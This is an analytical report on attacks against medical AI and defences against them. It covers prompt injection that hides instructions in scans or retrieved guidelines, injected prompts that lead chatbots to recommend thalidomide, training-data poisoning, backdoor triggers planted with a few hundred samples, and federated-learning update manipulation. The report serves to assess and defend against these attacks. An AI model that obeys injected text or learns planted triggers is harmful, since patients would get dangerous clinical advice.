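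Even so, the researchers didn't need to know the model because they knew the data path. They made the forgeries without using the screening model's weights or outputs, and the same forgeries fooled people. A vendor couldn't have prevented this by hiding the architecture or retraining the model, because a model that reports cancer is giving the right answer for the scan it received. In the threat model for the retinal product, the outside intruder knew only what was public about the model. The CT results are a reason not to be reassured by that if the intruder can reach the archive.

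### A connected glucose monitor

Some diabetes apps predict a patient's blood glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead and recommend an insulin dose. If the app wrongly predicts a high level, it may recommend insulin that pushes the patient's glucose dangerously low. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tested an attack meant to cause this harm.

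The commercial app they had in mind keeps its algorithm secret, so they attacked a published neural network as a stand-in. They used eight weeks of recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They made these assumptions about the attacker:

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Glucose sensor readings | The attacker can change them through a flaw in the Bluetooth link |
| Finger-prick tests, meals and insulin doses | The attacker can read them on the patient's phone but can't change them |
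| Model design, weights and training data | Unknown to the attacker |
| Insulin pump and cloud server | Secure |

Before the attack, the model's glucose predictions were typically off by about 18 mg/dL. The attack made the model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low, and in some cases it succeeded on every reading tested.

The attacker had more help than the table shows, because the attack software ranked possible false readings using the model's loss. An attacker with no knowledge of the model would have to estimate that loss from the model's outputs or from a surrogate model.

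But the attacker may not have needed this help. The false readings were all between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal, so the model received high readings and predicted a high level, as it should. A useful control would be an attacker who knows nothing about the model and sends a constant 300 mg/dL. If that worked equally well, the result would show the value of reaching the sensor but reveal little about the neural network.

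The researchers warn of a potentially fatal overdose, but the experiment measured predictions on recorded data, with no pump or patient. The warning also doesn't apply to every insulin system. According to *GlucOS* (2024), no automated insulin delivery system used deep neural networks at the time. Elnawawy and colleagues list an authorised insulin dose predictor that uses a deep neural network, and both statements could be true if that product only advises on doses. In a similar system described in *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), an anomaly detector looks for suspicious readings and the patient approves each dose before the pump delivers it. A patient who feels shaky and sweaty might doubt a high reading and do a finger-prick test, whose result this attacker can't change.

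The study's best lesson for assessors is that a flaw which looks minor in isolation can make another flaw more dangerous. An attacker who can only read data on a patient's phone can use meal times and recent doses to choose false glucose readings that fit the patient's day, which helps them exploit the sensor's flaw. A vendor who rates each device separately would miss this interaction.

Elnawawy and colleagues also examined 20 of the 521 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by late 2022. For 11 of these devices, they list no security guideline that the manufacturer followed. The developers of one retinal screening product assessed their own software but not the camera, which came with a computer running Windows 7.

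### Text that acts as an instruction

Language models give attackers a new way to use the data path. A model that can read may follow a sentence that appears in a photograph, whereas a classifier processes that sentence only as pixels. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as one in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as data.

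An attacker can put malicious text in the user's own message (direct injection) or in something the model reads while answering (indirect injection). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an indirect attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, only the ability to place text in a document, email or database record that the model will read. It therefore helps the attacker to know which files the model reads and when.

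In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models that accept both images and text. They used CT and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, microscope slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers that were easy to see. They attacked the models with an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, placed in the user's message, in the image itself or in the image before it.

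| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is roughly the difference between the first two figures, so it leaves out cancers the model would have missed anyway. But models that miss 17% to 41% of obvious cancers aren't ready for diagnosis, so the results don't show how vulnerable a model good enough for clinical use would be.

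The attacker needed no weights, training data or test queries, only a way to alter the image or message. Clusmann and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, such as through an image that an outside radiologist sends on a disc or a malicious browser extension on a hospital computer.

Knowing which model the hospital used would still have helped. Faint text that people would probably overlook worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Switching from obvious to faint text lowered the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14% on Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an attacker facing either Claude model would have had to choose between a stronger attack and a better-hidden one. Average success also varied by image type, from 32% on ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% on microscope slides.

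The researchers also asked a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This didn't significantly help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, presumably because the second copy read the same hidden text. Hospitals should therefore be wary of treating a second model as an independent check.

### Unsafe medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) is the Korean chatbot study in the AI Incident Database. Of its 216 conversations, 108 contained an attack and 108 were controls. The attacker altered the simulated patient's message before it reached the model, sometimes adding invented research or guidelines. The attacker wanted the model to recommend an unsuitable treatment, such as treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

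| Model | Unsafe advice | Still unsafe at the follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

These models are small and cheap, so in October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide case on three leading models with a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe advice in five of five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None gave it without an attack. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models or estimate a rate precisely. A model that gave unsafe advice 55% of the time would do so in all five attempts in about one test out of 20.

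This attacker knew the patient's situation and controlled the patient's browser, but knew nothing about the model's internals. Such an attacker could often rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen without fooling the model. Using the model saves the attacker work, since it writes a fluent answer and may defend it when the patient asks about safety. But even a model that resisted every injection wouldn't fully protect a patient with a compromised browser.

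Indirect injection is the more important test for a hospital, because many people can add text to a record or a library of guidelines. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared direct and indirect attacks on 13 models that anyone can download. In the indirect tests, the attacker controlled one document that the system retrieved to help it answer, such as a fake guideline update. The table gives results for six of the models with no added defences.

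| Model | Direct: serious harm | Indirect: serious harm | Indirect: moderate or serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.7% | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Meditron 70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3 8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

The last three models had extra medical training, which didn't make them safer. Across all 13, the medical models averaged 43% serious harm under indirect attack, compared with 15% for the general ones.

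The direct attacks look far more dangerous, but they were tested on medical exam questions, while the indirect attacks were tested on questions about research papers. A fair comparison would deliver the same false advice about the same question by both routes.

The scoring is also a problem. Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the language models under test, judged how harmful each answer was. It gave a usable judgment only 72.8% of the time, and the researchers counted the remaining answers as unsafe. Those cases can't have been spread evenly, since Qwen 2.5 32B scored only 1.6% on serious harm in the indirect test. Some of the highest figures may therefore partly reflect the judge's failures.

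The indirect rates also apply only once the system has retrieved the attacker's document. If it retrieved the document for only one relevant question in ten, the serious-harm rate for Llama 3.1 70B would fall from 37.5% to about 4%. An attacker who knows which library the system searches, and how it chooses documents, can reverse much of that drop by getting the document retrieved more often.

False information can mislead a model even if it contains no instruction. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes how researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The nine models tested often repeated such advice. Larger models tended to do better, though *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* mentions exceptions. A filter that searches for hidden commands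 would miss this attack, because the false sentence looks like any other sentence in the note. The false sentence could also poison a model that developers later train on such notes.

Tests of a chatbot's general safety don't show whether it will resist an attack on its user. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues asked six chatbots to write health disinformation (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). ChatGPT and Claude never did, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini could often be persuaded. Yet a month earlier, GPT-5 had recommended thalidomide in all five attacked conversations, where the user was the victim rather than the attacker and the model had been given apparent evidence that the drug was safe.

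#### Which of these models are out of date?

All the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the two injection studies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now have successors, as do Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The published rates therefore can't be applied to current models, which could be better or worse at ignoring injected text.

However, a hospital may still be running a superseded model. As an example of how slowly hospitals update their software, Finlayson and colleagues note that most US hospitals were still using a 1978 edition of the international disease codes in 2013, although a revised edition had been available since 1990. An assessor should ask for the exact version of the model inside a product, and ask the vendor to repeat the injection tests whenever the model changes.

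### What a human check can catch

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people check critical decisions, and many vendors would recommend the same against any of these attacks. Such a check helps more when the reviewer sees something the attacker couldn't change.

| Attack | What the reviewer could use |
|---|---|
| Invisible change to a photograph | The photograph, which still shows the disease |
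| Hidden text in a scan | The scan, which still shows the tumour |
| Forged CT scan | An earlier scan, a new scan or another test |
| False glucose readings | A finger-prick test or the patient's symptoms |
| False guideline in a library | The original publication |

In the first two cases, a doctor can overrule the model only if they look at the image rather than just the model's report. But Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so an attacker who alters only those would be hard to catch. Home devices have no specialist to check the result, and Elnawawy and colleagues add that in an emergency there may be no time to question it. Some products are designed to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input, and US regulators announced the first approval of such an image-reading algorithm in April 2018.

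Staff may also check only some of the answers. Suppose an eye specialist examines every patient whom the retinal product refers, but nobody looks at the photographs of the others. The specialist would soon notice if a fraudster made the product refer healthy patients, but nobody would check for disease that an attacker had hidden. A hospital can measure this protection by mixing photographs with answers it knows are wrong into the normal workload, with safeguards for patients, and counting how many false referrals and how many missed cases the staff correct.

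## Corrupting the training data: access against knowledge

Forged training records can corrupt a model's output for every later patient, whereas a forged scan affects the output for only one. Many hospital staff can add or alter records that a developer might use for training, so an assessor needs to know whether such an insider must also understand the algorithm to carry out an attack.

*Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) presents a poisoning attack that doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. The attack adds false records to the training set, either to cause errors in general or to push the model towards one answer. It worked in tests on six algorithms and five healthcare datasets. An attacker who had only summary statistics of the training data could still use it. In some cases, an attacker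 with no access to the data could too, though less effectively.

The same false records can mislead different algorithms. Suppose a hospital has blood test records for 100 healthy patients, whose readings average 4, and 100 sick patients, whose readings average 8. One model picks whichever average is nearer to a new reading, so it labels anyone above 6 as sick. An insider adds 25 records with a reading of 8 and the label "healthy". The healthy average rises to 4.8 and the threshold to 6.4, so the model now misses sick patients with readings between 6 and 6.4. A second model finds the five patients most similar to the new one and takes a majority vote. The same 25 records could make it label a patient whose reading is 8 as healthy, because the five nearest records might all be false.

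An insider who knew that the hospital used the first model could do much more damage with 25 records. Giving those records readings of 20 instead of 8 would raise the healthy average to 7.2 and the threshold to 7.6. The same records would have no effect on the second model, because no real patient has a reading near 20, and they would look absurd to anyone who checked. Knowing the algorithm therefore lets an insider do more damage with each false record, but an insider without that knowledge can still do some damage by copying sick patients' records and changing the labels. The amount depends on the algorithm even if the insider doesn't know which one is used. In the 2020 monitoring study, the random forest lost far less accuracy than the other models.

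*Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) gives a theoretical version of this result, proving that even a "blind" attacker can limit how well a model learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes several real cases outside medicine. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users, and extremists corrupted Google's image search by giving pictures of wheeled ovens an antisemitic label. Neither attack seems to have required any knowledge of the algorithm.

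### Three goals and what each requires

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning attacks by goal. The table applies their three categories to the invented retinal screening product.

| Goal | Example | What the attacker must know | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | More wrong answers for all patients | The possible labels | A large share of the records |
| Cause one chosen error | One patient's photograph gets "do not refer" | Roughly what that photograph will look like | Retraining before the patient's visit |
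| Plant a hidden trigger | Any photograph with a small mark in the corner gets "do not refer" | Whether the mark survives resizing and compression | A way to put the mark on later photographs |

They call the second kind "targeted", meaning that the attacker chooses the patient. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker instead seeks a particular wrong label. They also point out that some attacks work only if the attacker knows the test inputs in advance, which earlier papers had assumed without saying so.

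None of the three goals requires the model's weights. Knowing the model still helps an attacker choose the most damaging records, and most black-box poisoning methods calculate those records on a surrogate model. In the FAIL experiments, which aimed to cause one chosen error, hiding the algorithm from the attacker weakened the malware attack much less than hiding the features did.

A developer is most likely to notice a fall in overall accuracy, and Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues' countermeasures monitor accuracy measures for unusual changes. A hidden trigger could escape this check because the test images don't contain it.

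A trigger can also work with very few records, because no untampered record contains it. Suppose a training set contains a million chest X-rays, of which 100,000 show pneumonia. If an insider relabels 250 of those as normal, the other 99,750 still teach the model the right answer. But if the insider also adds a small mark to those 250, every X-ray with the mark is labeled "normal". Adding ten million unmarked X-rays wouldn't change this.

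### Where "100 to 500 samples" comes from

In their 2026 analysis, Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of training set size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. If so, one insider could add enough samples in a few weeks.

They cite five papers for the range, all general security research. Wan and others studied instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and answers. Rando and Tramèr studied training on human feedback. *BadNets* and *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* are more general papers on planting triggers in neural networks. The fifth, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), is the main source for the claim that dataset size doesn't matter.

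Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned text was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the low end of the "100 to 500" range doesn't apply to this experiment.

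The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They did not use the model's weights to design the poisoned examples in either experiment, so an attacker who could write to the training data could have done the same without access to the weights.

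The number 250 may not apply directly to a hospital. The experiments used no clinical data, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. In a related test, further training on clean text weakened the trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't check whether triggers planted at the start would survive the safety training that normally follows. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that healthcare increasingly uses models with more than 100 billion parameters, far larger than any in these tests.

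The 2026 analysis also includes a table that credits its sample counts to particular papers, and some of the credits look wrong.

| What the analysis reports | Paper it credits | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 250–500 samples for language models with 0.6–13 billion parameters | Wan and others | The numbers match Souly and colleagues' experiments |
| 200–400 samples for vision transformers | *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) | Researchers introduced vision transformers in 2020 |
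| 250 samples from one site in shared training | Wan and others | The paper concerns instruction tuning, not shared training |

For convolutional networks, the analysis cites *BadNets* and lists standard image collections and "some medical imaging datasets", which it doesn't name. An assessor of a radiology product should find the original medical experiment before quoting the analysis's figure.

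#### The hypothetical scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues report medium confidence in five of their eight hypothetical attack scenarios and low confidence in the other three. They reserve a high rating for scenarios that healthcare-relevant experiments directly support. Their estimates of detection time, often 6 to 12 months, are expert judgment.

In one scenario that applies the fixed-count result, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a set of a million so that the model misses pneumonia in one demographic group. The result may not hold here because a demographic group, unlike a rare trigger, can already appear in many correctly labelled images. If the set included 10,000 correctly labelled X-rays of women over 70 with pneumonia, adding 250 more labelled "normal" would mean that only about 2% of that group's pneumonia images were mislabelled, and the model would probably still learn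 mostly from the other 98%.

Another scenario, one of the low-confidence ones, involves people with no access to the hospital's computers. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000 in total. An AI note-taking tool records the visits, and the hospital later trains its models on the notes. The attacker would need to know that the hospital trains on its notes, but not which algorithm it uses. The example triggers include the phrase "started after changing my diet", which real patients also say, so genuine records could again contradict the false ones.

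### Medical misinformation in web text

In 2025, Alber and others at New York University tested whether false medical articles could poison a language model trained on the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and the Pile contained more than 14 million references to them. They wrote false articles with GPT-3.5 and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered text produced more misinformation about the chosen topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

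When the researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* instead reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Both figures could be right, since the first is a share of answers and the second is an increase. But the 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an unpoisoned model was wrong.

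The researchers altered copies of the Pile and trained their own models on them. NYU Langone, their own institution, misleadingly describes the attack as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. TechSpot's account mentions LLaMA 2 only in a cost estimate. Poisoning its training set of two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at the same rate would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate.

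That estimate is based on the assumption that an attacker needs more articles as the training set grows, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every size they tested. The type of attack may explain the difference. A false claim about a common drug competes with all the true statements about it, whereas an invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data. If so, the share of false text matters for common topics, and an obscure drug mentioned on only a few hundred pages would be easier to attack. Neither study tested this directly.

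These attackers needed no access to a model, but they needed to know how its developer collects data. NYU Langone describes false articles hidden in a web page's code and timed to coincide with automated data collection. Who can corrupt the training data depends on where it comes from. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that BioBERT, a medical language model, was trained on biomedical articles, while GatorTron was trained on health records with patients' identities removed. Outsiders can try to publish a false article, but they would usually need an insider's help or a break-in to alter health records.

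#### Why benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned data also scored similarly to GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean data on three sets of medical questions.

Benchmarks may miss the harm partly because few of their questions concern the poisoned topics. If five questions out of 1,000 do, getting all five wrong lowers the score by only half a percentage point. This can't fully explain Alber's result, because the harm extended to other medical subjects. Benchmarks may also miss harm because choosing the right answer from a list is a different task from writing safe advice.

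An attacker who can edit a model doesn't need to poison its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false medical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and its performance on other medical tasks was largely unchanged. This attack requires access to the weights, which a vendor engineer might have but someone who only writes web pages wouldn't.

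Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph supports the claims made about them. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7% according to the review. The two figures imply that about one warning in five was false. The check doesn't require knowing how the attacker poisoned the model, but it can't confirm a claim that is missing from the graph. The researchers also tried to repair the poisoned models with different prompts and further instruction tuning, but neither worked.

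In systems that search documents before answering, hidden instructions in the retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026). A hospital with limited time should probably test its document library first.

### When hospitals train a model together

In federated learning, a dishonest hospital can have both write access and detailed knowledge, because it controls its own records and usually receives the current weights. In a simple version, the server averages the changes that $n$ hospitals send back:

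$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k .$$

Here $w$ stands for the current weights and $\Delta_k$ for the change that hospital $k$ sends.

The invented alarm model gave blood oxygen a weight of −2, so low oxygen made the alarm more likely to sound. Suppose 20 hospitals are training this model together and have nearly finished, so the changes sent by honest hospitals are close to zero. One hospital wants the alarm to ignore oxygen, which requires raising the weight to 0, an average change of +2. If it sends a change of +40, the average across all 20 hospitals will be about +2. To choose that number, the hospital has to know the current weight, the number of partners and the averaging rule.

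An insider who can alter only the hospital's patient records has much less power. For example, training on false records might change the local weight by 1, which averaging would reduce to 0.05. A threat model needs separate rows for a technician and the person who runs the training software, even though they may work at the same hospital.

Many servers reject changes as large as +40, so an attacker also benefits from knowing the server's limit and can then send a smaller false change in every round. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers kept their changes within the normal range and got past rules designed to resist dishonest participants.

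In another example, Abtahi and colleagues suppose that one of 50 hospitals adds 250 poisoned samples to its 20,000 genuine ones. The poisoned samples would make up 0.025% of the combined data, which they consider enough to plant a trigger. The fixed-count experiments don't establish this, because each model in them was trained on data held in one place. With 50 equally weighted hospitals, averaging keeps only a fiftieth of what one hospital's model learned about the trigger in each round. The attacker might make up for this over repeated rounds, or by multiplying the hospital's change by 50 before sending it. One of the eight hypothetical scenarios is a fuller version of this attack, in which a shared pathology model misclassifies rare cancers at every hospital.

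A vendor can measure these effects in a simulation with existing hospital data. One simulated hospital would attack in three ways, with the same trigger each time:

| Attack | Sees the current weights? | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Add the trigger to 250 randomly chosen records and relabel them | No | Records |
| Use the weights to choose the most damaging 250 records | Yes | Records |
| Alter the change sent to the server | Yes | Records and changes |

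The difference between the first two results would show how much knowing the weights helps an attacker who controls only records. The difference between the last two would show how much an attacker gains from controlling the training software. The vendor should also continue honest training for several rounds after the attack stops, to see whether the trigger fades.

### How far write access replaces knowledge

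An attacker with write access to the training data can lower a model's accuracy or plant a simple trigger with little knowledge of the model. The Souly experiments are the best evidence for this, though they aren't medical. The attacker still needs to know how records reach the training set, because false records have no effect if the developer removes them or never trains on them. The attacker also needs to know enough about normal records to avoid suspicion.

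The type of write access matters too. Suppose a technician at one of the retinal product's partner hospitals takes the photographs, but an eye specialist labels them. The technician can't change the labels, but could add a small mark only to photographs of eyes that look healthy. The specialist would correctly label all of these "do not refer", so the mark would always appear with that label. At 25 healthy patients a day, the technician could mark 250 photographs in ten working days. The attack would probably need more than that, because the model can already predict the label from the healthy retina and is less likely to learn the mark. To trigger a wrong result, the technician would then have to mark a sick patient's photograph.

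The technician should therefore be listed in the product's threat model despite knowing almost nothing about the network. The hospital data scientist in the earlier example knows much more, but works at a hospital that doesn't contribute training data. The technician poses the greater poisoning threat, unless the data scientist can persuade somebody at a partner hospital to help.

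## Choosing defences from the threat assumptions

A vendor can protect a clinical model by withholding information from attackers, or by adding defences that work even if attackers know about them. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on secrecy. Bortsova and colleagues, who found that attacks transfer better between similar models, advise vendors to reveal less about their products and to avoid standard components. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume the attacker knows exactly how it works.

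### Secrecy or openness?

Bortsova and colleagues address vendors of products whose users have a reason to manipulate the output and could alter the input unnoticed. They advise these vendors to withhold the network's design, its starting weights, the names of any public training data, and details of the patients and scanners. They also suggest replacing popular networks with custom ones and perhaps giving up pre-training. They recommend these measures only in addition to other defences, because they consider every known defence partly effective at best.

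Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that cryptographers still use. Under this rule, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. A random number newly generated for each input qualifies as such a secret, but a network's architecture doesn't, because if it leaks, the vendor has to train and test a new model.

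The two groups are partly answering different questions. A worst-case test measures how often an attacker with full knowledge succeeds, while a realistic test measures how often a particular attacker succeeds with the knowledge they probably have. Bortsova and colleagues accept worst-case tests as a way to find the limit of an attacker's success, but they want published studies to include realistic tests too. They say realistic tests may be the most useful kind for a company privately assessing its own product.

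A hospital choosing between products needs both. Suppose two vendors report these invented attack success rates:

| Product | Attacker knows the design | Attacker doesn't know the design |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 95% | 20% |

A does better in the worst-case test, but B does better in the realistic one. If $q$ is the chance that the design leaks before an attack, the attack's expected success rate is $50 + 10q$ per cent against A and $20 + 75q$ per cent against B. The rates are equal when $q$ is about 0.46, so B is safer only if the chance of a leak is below that. An assessor needs the results of both tests to calculate this threshold.

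Worst-case tests also help reveal rare accidents. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search might find it.

Even a worst-case test covers only the changes it allows, which in most tests are small changes to pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit is a poor match for real threats, though they think a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* recommends adding tests with AI-generated changes that look clinically plausible. It also suggests having radiologists score the altered images to check that the disease is still visible.

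### How much does secrecy help?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the case for secrecy with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices. In their game, a vendor uses either an ordinary model or one trained to resist attacks. The attacker has no access to that model and must develop the attack on a surrogate, choosing either an ordinary or a defended one. The researchers measured the game's outcomes using nine attacks and 181 models that classify everyday photographs.

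Attackers usually did better when their surrogate matched the vendor's choice. The table shows the percentage of photographs the target got wrong under one attack.

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A vendor who announces that the model is defended should expect the attacker to use a defended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. A vendor who says nothing can do slightly better by sometimes using the ordinary model. If the vendor does this for a share $q$ of the photographs, the attacker's two options are equally good when

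$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy has saved the vendor 0.34 percentage points.

Revealing whether the model was defended lowered the vendor's score by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and did not lower it in the other seven. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, this disclosure lowered the score by 0.18 points on one dataset and not at all on the other. These results support Fenaux and colleagues' conclusion that transparency can harm security, but the harm in their game is very small.

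The vendor could get even this small benefit without keeping its policy secret. It could announce that it picks a model at random for each photograph and uses the ordinary one 21.5% of the time, and the attacker would still do no better than 36.07%. Announcing the choice hurts the vendor in their game only because a vendor who announces it must use the same model every time. The vendor only has to hide which model it picked for each photograph, and Carlini and colleagues would accept that secret.

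However, the study tests only one secret, whether the model is defended, and hiding more about the model may protect it much better. In Bortsova and colleagues' test on eye images, an attacker whose surrogate matched the target's architecture and pre-training did far more damage than one whose surrogate matched neither. Keeping the architecture and pre-training secret would be valuable if attackers couldn't guess them.

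### What secrecy costs patients

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults. If a vendor hides the source of its training photographs, researchers can't check whether they include enough older patients or enough images from a particular camera. Bortsova and colleagues want vendors to keep publishing how they evaluated a product and on what data, because otherwise nobody could confirm that the product was safe. A vendor can also give the training details to hospitals and regulators under a confidentiality agreement, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

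Avoiding standard components can also make a product less accurate. In the eye test, when there was no attack, giving up pre-training reduced the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86. Suppose the scores of healthy and sick patients follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital sets the threshold so that 10% of healthy patients get an unnecessary referral. The pre-trained model would then find 82% of patients with retinal damage, and the model without pre-training would find 60%. For every 1,000 patients with retinal damage, the model without pre-training would miss about 220 more, even if no one attacked it.

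Bortsova and colleagues recommend leaving out pre-training only if doing so doesn't significantly reduce performance. By that rule, the eye model should still be pre-trained, but the lymph node model could be trained without it, since pre-training didn't improve its AUC.

### Which defences still work once the attacker knows?

Every defence depends on an assumption about what the attacker can't do or doesn't know. An assessor can compare these assumptions with the rows of the threat model.

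| Defence | What it assumes | Does it still work if the attacker knows about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Query limits | The attacker needs many answers from the product | Yes, but not against attacks built on a surrogate |
| Coarse outputs, such as a label with no score | The attacker needs scores | Partly, because some attacks need only labels |
| Private training data | The attacker has no good substitute | Partly, until the data leak |
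| Secret design | The attacker can't guess or discover it | No, if the attacker knows the design itself |
| Several different models | One altered image won't fool them all | Partly, because an attacker can design for several models |
| Adversarial training | The attacker stays within the changes used in training | Partly |
| Input detection | Altered images look unusual to the detector | Often not |
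| Signed images | The attacker changes the image after signing and has no key | Yes |
| Record provenance | The attacker can't edit the log | Yes, mainly for tracing and repair |
| Independent confirmation | The attacker can't alter the second source | Yes |

*Query limits* work well against attacks that need many queries, such as building a universal pattern. Fenaux and colleagues say that limits can stop most query attacks, but that seems too optimistic for the newest ones. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs about 130 labels would take two days.

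Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models from different vendors, along with older versions of the same model, and having clinicians investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. They describe the proposal as unvalidated and haven't assessed its computing costs. Older versions won't help if they were trained on the same poisoned records.

Disagreements are also common without an attack. Abtahi and colleagues say that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases. If two models disagree on 4% of a clinic's 7,500 photographs a year, there will be about 300 disagreements, and chance will often move the total by 17 in either direction. Twenty attacked photographs would be hard to notice in that total. But if ten clinicians share the work equally and all twenty come from one of them, that clinician would have about 50 disagreements instead of the usual 30, which would stand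 out. The hospital should count disagreements by clinician as well as in total.

*Signed images* protect the path between the camera and the model. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the image, and the server checks that the signature still matches. Changing one pixel breaks the match. The key meets Carlini and colleagues' standard for a good secret because the hospital can replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the model. The server has to check the original file before resizing or compressing it, since those steps also change pixels. A signature doesn't help if someone puts a sticker on the lens, steals the key, or changes the image after the server has checked it.

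*Record provenance* is a log of who added or changed each training record, and when. It would let the developer compare photographs by technician and remove one person's records if they looked suspicious, though it wouldn't stop a technician from adding a small mark to some of the photographs they take. Hospitals sometimes avoid such comparisons because they fear breaking privacy law. Abtahi and colleagues point out that US and EU rules both allow some processing of this kind, so the obstacles are mainly practical.

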